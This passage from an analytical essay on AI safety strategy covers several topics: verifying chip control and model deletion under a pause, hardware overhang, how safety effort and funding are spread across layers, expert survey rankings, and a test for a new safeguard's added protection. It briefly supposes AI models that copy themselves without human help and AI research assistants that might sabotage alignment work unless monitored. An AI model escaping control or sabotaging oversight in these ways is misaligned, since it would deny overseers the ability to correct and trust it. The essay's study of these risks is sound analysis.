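Deletion is hard to verify partly because developers train a frontier model on many chips at once and save copies along the way, so many copies exist before anyone has tested the finished version. Barnett notes that even tamper-proof records might miss a copy that someone extracted by measuring a chip's electrical behavior. The developer has the best access and might itself keep a copy. Other governments would then have to monitor that developer's inference indefinitely, without knowing whether someone had moved a copy elsewhere before the monitoring began.

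After a public release, control would require finding every small cluster in the world. Barnett also considers models that could obtain computing power and copy themselves without human help. He cites a RAND report on extreme responses, including attempts to shut down the internet, and doubts that even these would be enough.

### Unused hardware at the end of a pause

A pause could also increase danger later. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes this argument, which researchers call hardware overhang. Suppose governments banned all progress in AI for five years and then lifted the ban completely. Chips would keep improving during the ban, so once it ended, developers could immediately train with far more computation than before, and capabilities might jump. AI Impacts explains that safety researchers would then have less time to work with each new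 generation of models, so it might have been better not to pause.

Growth in the number of chips would add more to an overhang than improvements in each chip. At 1.3-fold a year, chips would improve 3.7-fold in five years, which would not create a large overhang on its own. If the world's AI computing power kept doubling every nine months, it would grow about 100-fold in the same period. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they could not train new models on them, but demand for inference could keep sales high.

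AI Impacts looked for similar jumps in other technologies that depend on one important input, as vehicles depend on engines, and found none. A reader replied that progress in those technologies may have been limited by research on the technologies themselves, while AI could be limited by computation, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses. That possibility makes the historical record only weak evidence against an overhang.

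Stopping the production of training-capable chips answers the argument more directly, because the stock of these chips could not grow during the pause and some of it would wear out. Governments could still allow inference-only chips, which would add little to anyone's ability to train when the pause ended. They could also raise the training limit in steps instead of lifting it all at once.

However, halting chip production does not stop better algorithms from accumulating unused. If algorithmic progress tripled the training each chip could do every year, then after five years an old chip could do the work of 243 at the start. If research limits slowed progress to a tenth of that speed, five years would bring only half a year's progress, and each chip could do the work of 1.7. Without research limits, a pause in training and chip production could still end in a jump in AI capabilities.

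### What has to accompany chip control

The formula lets us compare the supporting measures. With a 100-fold gap and *g* = 10, control lasts two years. To extend that to four years only by finding hidden chips, inspectors would have to shrink the largest hidden cluster from 1,000 chips to 10. Halving the speed of algorithmic progress would also extend it to four years. Finding the first large hidden sites is essential, but after that, limiting research probably adds more time than searching harder for small sites.

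The legal training limit would also have to fall. The frontier run in the earlier example used 350 times as many operations as the Scher agreement's limit of 10^24. At *g* = 10, a developer could match that run legally after two and a half years. To keep the same gap, the limit would have to fall tenfold every year, and it would soon restrict small academic projects. Slower progress would therefore also make the rules less intrusive.

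Some preparation would help whether or not governments agree to a pause. Barnett wants new chips to work only if their location is verified, and he wants small customers to rent computing power from large data centers instead of buying chips. He would also keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections. All three measures would limit the number of chips that could go missing. Companies would also need to protect their most capable models from theft, since a violator who stole one could skip most of the training.

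Governments also need a better estimate of *g*, and AI companies have most of the evidence. Chan and colleagues propose that companies tell governments and outside auditors how much their algorithmic efficiency has improved and what share of their research AI performs. If those reports showed tenfold progress a year instead of threefold, governments would know that control would last two years instead of four if a hidden site had 1,000 chips.

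## Expert judgment on how AI safety effort is spread

To make chip control last longer, governments would need people who can find hidden chips, design research limits and measure algorithmic progress. Few people can do this work, and many of them could instead work on monitoring, testing or interpretability. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that AI safety organizations had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in September 2025, up from 400 in 2022.

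Delaney worries that the field may be using its people badly by building many lesser safeguards because aligning a superintelligence looks too hard. He allows one exception, that weaker AI systems might do the alignment research for us, and thinks this is probably the main reasonable plan. That exception covers a lot of current work, because if AI systems do the research, someone has to check it and stop them from sabotaging it. Monitoring them is therefore part of aligning a superintelligence.

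Two replies to his post address whether defense in depth excuses weak work. Chris Leong wrote that you can't put six children in front of a tank and call it defense in depth. Zeshen wrote that even a great barrier should have another behind it, but that this doesn't justify using weaker ones. Both seem right about the principle, but Delaney's charge is about how people behave, and a researcher can use a sound principle to excuse a weak project.

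Leong added that the term would be odd if most of the protection came from a few layers. That standard would exclude many real systems. In the beta-factor example where a tenth of failures shared a cause, three layers gave nearly as much protection as ten.

### When spreading effort makes sense

The best reason to spread effort is that returns diminish. Delaney's example is nuclear deterrence, where a tenth warhead adds far more than a thousandth. To take an invented AI example, suppose the first $10 million spent on chip verification cuts expected risk by 8 units, the second by 4 and the third by 2, while the first $10 million spent on monitoring cuts it by 3. A funder with $30 million should spend $20 million on verification and $10 million on monitoring, which cuts risk by 15 units, compared with 14 for verification alone. The best split is still unequal, and a third area where the first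 $10 million would cut risk by only 1 unit gets nothing.

People and funders also differ in what they can do. A microbiologist can't quickly become a chip engineer, and some funders are too small to pay for large projects. *AI safety funder bulletin* describes a fund that gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. A grant of that size could pay for a study of one monitor, but hardly for a working inspection system.

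Separate threats may need separate defenses. Delaney points out that screening synthetic DNA orders does nothing about a virus that spreads from animals, and watching for animal viruses may miss one that people made. AI also poses separate threats. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which collected judgments from more than 270 experts, quotes one who called the centralization of power perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk. A pause on frontier training would not remove that risk and could make it worse by protecting the companies that already lead.

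Doubt about which lever will work favors spreading effort only if returns diminish or if people can learn something and then move. Suppose two levers each have an independent 50% chance of being workable, and spending the whole budget on a workable one would cut risk by 60%. Spending everything on one lever gives an expected cut of 30%. Splitting the budget also gives 30% if returns are constant and the two effects add up. But if a tenth of the budget were enough to find out whether a lever works, a funder could test both and put the remaining 80% into one that passed. There is a 75% chance that at least one passes, so the expected cut would be 36%. Doubt is therefore a better argument for running several small trials and then concentrating the budget than for funding everything indefinitely.

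### When concentration makes sense

Delaney thinks returns may increase at small scale, so a funder with one full-time researcher to assign should probably choose a single layer. Projects can also differ greatly in value. He suggests, without giving figures, that masks, distancing, contact tracing and lockdowns early in the Covid pandemic may have been less cost-effective than spending more to speed up vaccine testing and approval. If he is right, the other layers took effort away from vaccines, the layer that mattered most.

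Some levers need a minimum effort to work at all. One proposed standard for a verified pause would require owners to account for more than 95% of their chips' computation. A cheaper system that accounted for only 60% would leave 40% available for secret training, so it might be worth very little to a government deciding whether to sign. Or suppose ten verification projects each need 40 engineers to produce a usable prototype, and only 100 engineers are available. If each project gets ten engineers, none succeeds, but the field could complete two projects by concentrating on them.

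A funder who considers only what the next small grant would achieve would never support such a project, because each grant achieves nothing until the total passes the minimum. A funder could also make the opposite mistake and keep supporting a project that has produced nothing, because its leaders can always claim to be just short of the minimum.

### What researchers rank highest

The most detailed ranking of research areas comes from O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) in *Expert Survey*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Participants chose the fields they knew and rated, from 1 to 5, their agreement with two statements about areas within them. The first was that solving an area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm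 from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average scores for importance and tractability to rank the areas. They dropped 29 that had two or fewer ratings on either statement, which left 76. Some of the results were:

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Rank |
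|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 1 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 4 |
| Debate | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 32 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 39 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 44 |
| Iterated amplification | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | 47 |
| Hardware monitoring and verification | 3.57 (7) | 3.50 (6) | 49 |

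Eight of the top ten areas help people anticipate dangerous capabilities, mostly through evaluations. Work on the alignment problem itself ranked lower. Iterated amplification, which had one of the shortest lists of weaknesses in Dung and Mai's table, ranked 47th. Raters considered it important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. We would expect this pattern if Delaney's suspicion were correct, but also if the raters were right about where $10 million would achieve the most.

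The ranking for hardware verification is close to meaningless. Its importance score came from seven people who disagreed widely. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.3 to 4.9, a range that includes the average scores of 72 of the 76 areas. Four of the ten areas with the most disagreement concern hardware and data center security. The survey also left out governance, and it described hardware verification mainly as a way to detect theft and tampering, so the raters may not have been thinking about treaties.

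Larger samples would not fix two other problems. First, the scale measures agreement that an area would "significantly" reduce risk, so an area that removed 80% of the risk and one that removed 10% could both score 5, and the scores can't show which area is decisive. Second, tractability means what $10 million can do in two years, so work that needs a larger minimum budget ranks lower. Access control would have tied for third place with a tractability score of 4.25. O'Brien and colleagues recognize this problem and recommend larger programs lasting two to five years for security work that is important but hard to advance cheaply.

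### What leaders would fund next

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), which did include governance, reports the answers of 59 people invited to the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026. They rated how the field should change its effort on each risk, from much less (−2) to much more (+2). People using AI to seize power had the highest average rating, at +0.78. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, methods for preventing the concentration of power had received too few ratings to rank.

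On average, respondents slightly preferred less work on misaligned AI taking over (−0.14). Those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned toward more of this work, while those who expected it later leaned toward less. When asked to choose up to three of 14 sub-fields that should get significantly more resources, respondents favored advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between the United States and China. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth.

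These answers give some support to people who want more political effort, but they don't show how many respondents wanted a pause. One respondent wanted a separate category for a slowdown or pause and said it should get "much more" effort, because all the alternatives looked so fragile.

The sample may also have underrepresented supporters of a pause. One commenter on the results guessed that the people invited represent about 30% of thinking about AI safety and extreme risks. Another listed MIRI and PauseAI among the groups outside the main circle. An organizer accepted that the guests were selected for similar views, but thought the first commenter overstated how much the event's agenda and reading list had influenced the answers. The question was also ambiguous, since some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget while others wanted more of everything.

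### Where the people and money are

The staffing count assigns each technical organization to one category. Adding up the entries for organizations still active in 2025 gives the following totals:

| Category | Full-time equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 210 | 34% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 16% |
| Language model safety | 82 | 13% |
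| AI security, and control of untrusted models | 32 | 5% |
| Agent foundations and other theory | 12 | 2% |
| Everything else | 66 | 11% |

These numbers are rough. The count places all 40 of Anthropic's safety staff under interpretability and lists the organization Apart Research twice. One commenter thought it missed many people who work on safety at organizations that don't use the label. Another commenter, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought perhaps a quarter of his center's 25 listed staff did relevant work.

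The theory category includes agent foundations, the mathematical study of systems that pursue goals, which researchers once treated as a direct route to alignment. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a timeline of research directions, lists only one event in agent foundations for 2024, MIRI's change of direction, but notes that people still write papers on the subject. If theory is the central problem, 2% of technical staff is a very small share. But many researchers who study language models would say they are working on alignment too, so the data can't show how many people have given up on alignment.

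Funding for AI safety has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the foundation, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024. Manifund, a grantmaking platform, puts the 2025 figure at $351 million. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder, recommended about $34 million for 89 organizations, an average of roughly $380,000 each, with 86% of the money going to AI.

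None of these totals is broken down by research area. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* relays one partial breakdown, in which 68% of Open Philanthropy's $28 million in recorded technical safety grants for 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. The $28 million is a sixth of the foundation's total commitments that year, which covered a wider range of work. If the 68% figure is right, the largest funder's technical grants were concentrated on measuring what models can do.

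The share of effort going to verification and compute governance is unknown, because neither the staffing count nor the funding totals have a category for them. The count puts all 40 staff at the Centre for the Governance of AI under "governance", whatever they study. It omits the Existential Risk Observatory, where Koopmanschap and Barten studied hidden chips. MIRI and PauseAI, which both want a halt, together had 25 staff, or about 2% of the total, but most people working on verification may be elsewhere. Asking each organization how much staff time it spends on verification and compute governance would give a better count.

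### Whether shared responsibility lowers effort

Social loafing is the tendency to work less hard when one's output is pooled with that of others. In a 1979 experiment by Latané, Williams and Harkins, people who wrongly believed they were shouting with five others made about three-quarters as much noise as when they thought they were alone. Karau and Williams (1993), in *Social Loafing*, combined 78 studies and found that working in a group reduced effort by an average of 0.44 standard deviations. If effort is normally distributed, the typical person in a group works about as hard as someone at the 33rd percentile of people working alone.

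Karau and Williams also found that people loaf less when others can evaluate their individual work, when the task matters to them, and when they expect their co-workers to do badly. AI safety researchers publish under their own names, and many believe their work is extremely important, so the average effect in short laboratory tasks probably overstates any loafing among them.

The research is also about how hard people work, while Delaney's charge is about what they choose to work on. Someone can work 60 hours a week on a safeguard that hardly matters. Loafing could be a bigger problem for jobs that no team owns, such as measuring how often one company's filter and another company's monitor miss the same attack. Each team gets credit for its own layer, and nobody is personally blamed if the layers fail together. Sagan's argument about shirking guards fits these shared jobs better than work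 on a single layer.

No published study appears to show that belief in layered safeguards leads researchers to do low-impact work. Disappointing results could also lead researchers to believe in layers. Nanda, for example, came to recommend a portfolio after concluding that interpretability would not provide reliable safeguards.

An experiment could separate the two. A fellowship program could randomly give half its applicants an essay presenting safety as many overlapping layers, and the other half an equally long essay arguing that one or two safeguards will have to provide most of the protection. Each applicant would then propose a project. Judges who didn't know which essay an applicant had read would estimate how likely the project was to succeed and how much risk it would remove if it did. The program would need about 100 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a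 difference of 0.4 standard deviations. The judges' estimates would be the least reliable part, because experts disagree so much about which work matters. The experiment could also miss the influence of colleagues and funders over several years.

### A test for a proposed layer

Funders can judge a proposed safeguard without settling any of this. They need to know which failures it would stop that the existing safeguards would not, and how many. In symbols,

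risk removed = P(existing layers all fail) × P(new layer works | existing layers all fail)

Suppose a company's existing layers let through 2% of attacks. A new filter stops 90% of attacks when engineers test it alone, which suggests it would cut that rate by 1.8 percentage points. But if it stops only 10% of the attacks that get past the other layers, it cuts the rate by 0.2 points, a ninth as much.

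A developer can measure the second probability by collecting attacks that have already beaten the existing layers and testing the new layer on them. If it stopped five out of 50, the estimate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 22%. That is imprecise, but enough to reject a claim of 90%. The developer should then tell the attackers about the new layer and let them try again. The developer should also compare the result with what the same engineers could achieve by strengthening an existing layer or removing a shared cause of failure.

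Evaluations fare worse under this test than they did with the experts. An evaluation stops a dangerous model only if someone acts on the result. If it detects 80% of dangerous models but the developer holds back only a quarter of those, 20% are stopped. In a case like OpenAI's release of Astra, giving the outside testers power over the release decision might add more protection than improving the evaluation.

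Chip control and a verified pause do well on the first part of the test because they could stop a developer that has switched off its safeguards or never built any. Filters at other companies can't do that, however many there are. For the second part, supporters of these measures would have to estimate how many such developers would still get enough chips, and the available studies give only wide ranges for how many chips could stay hidden.
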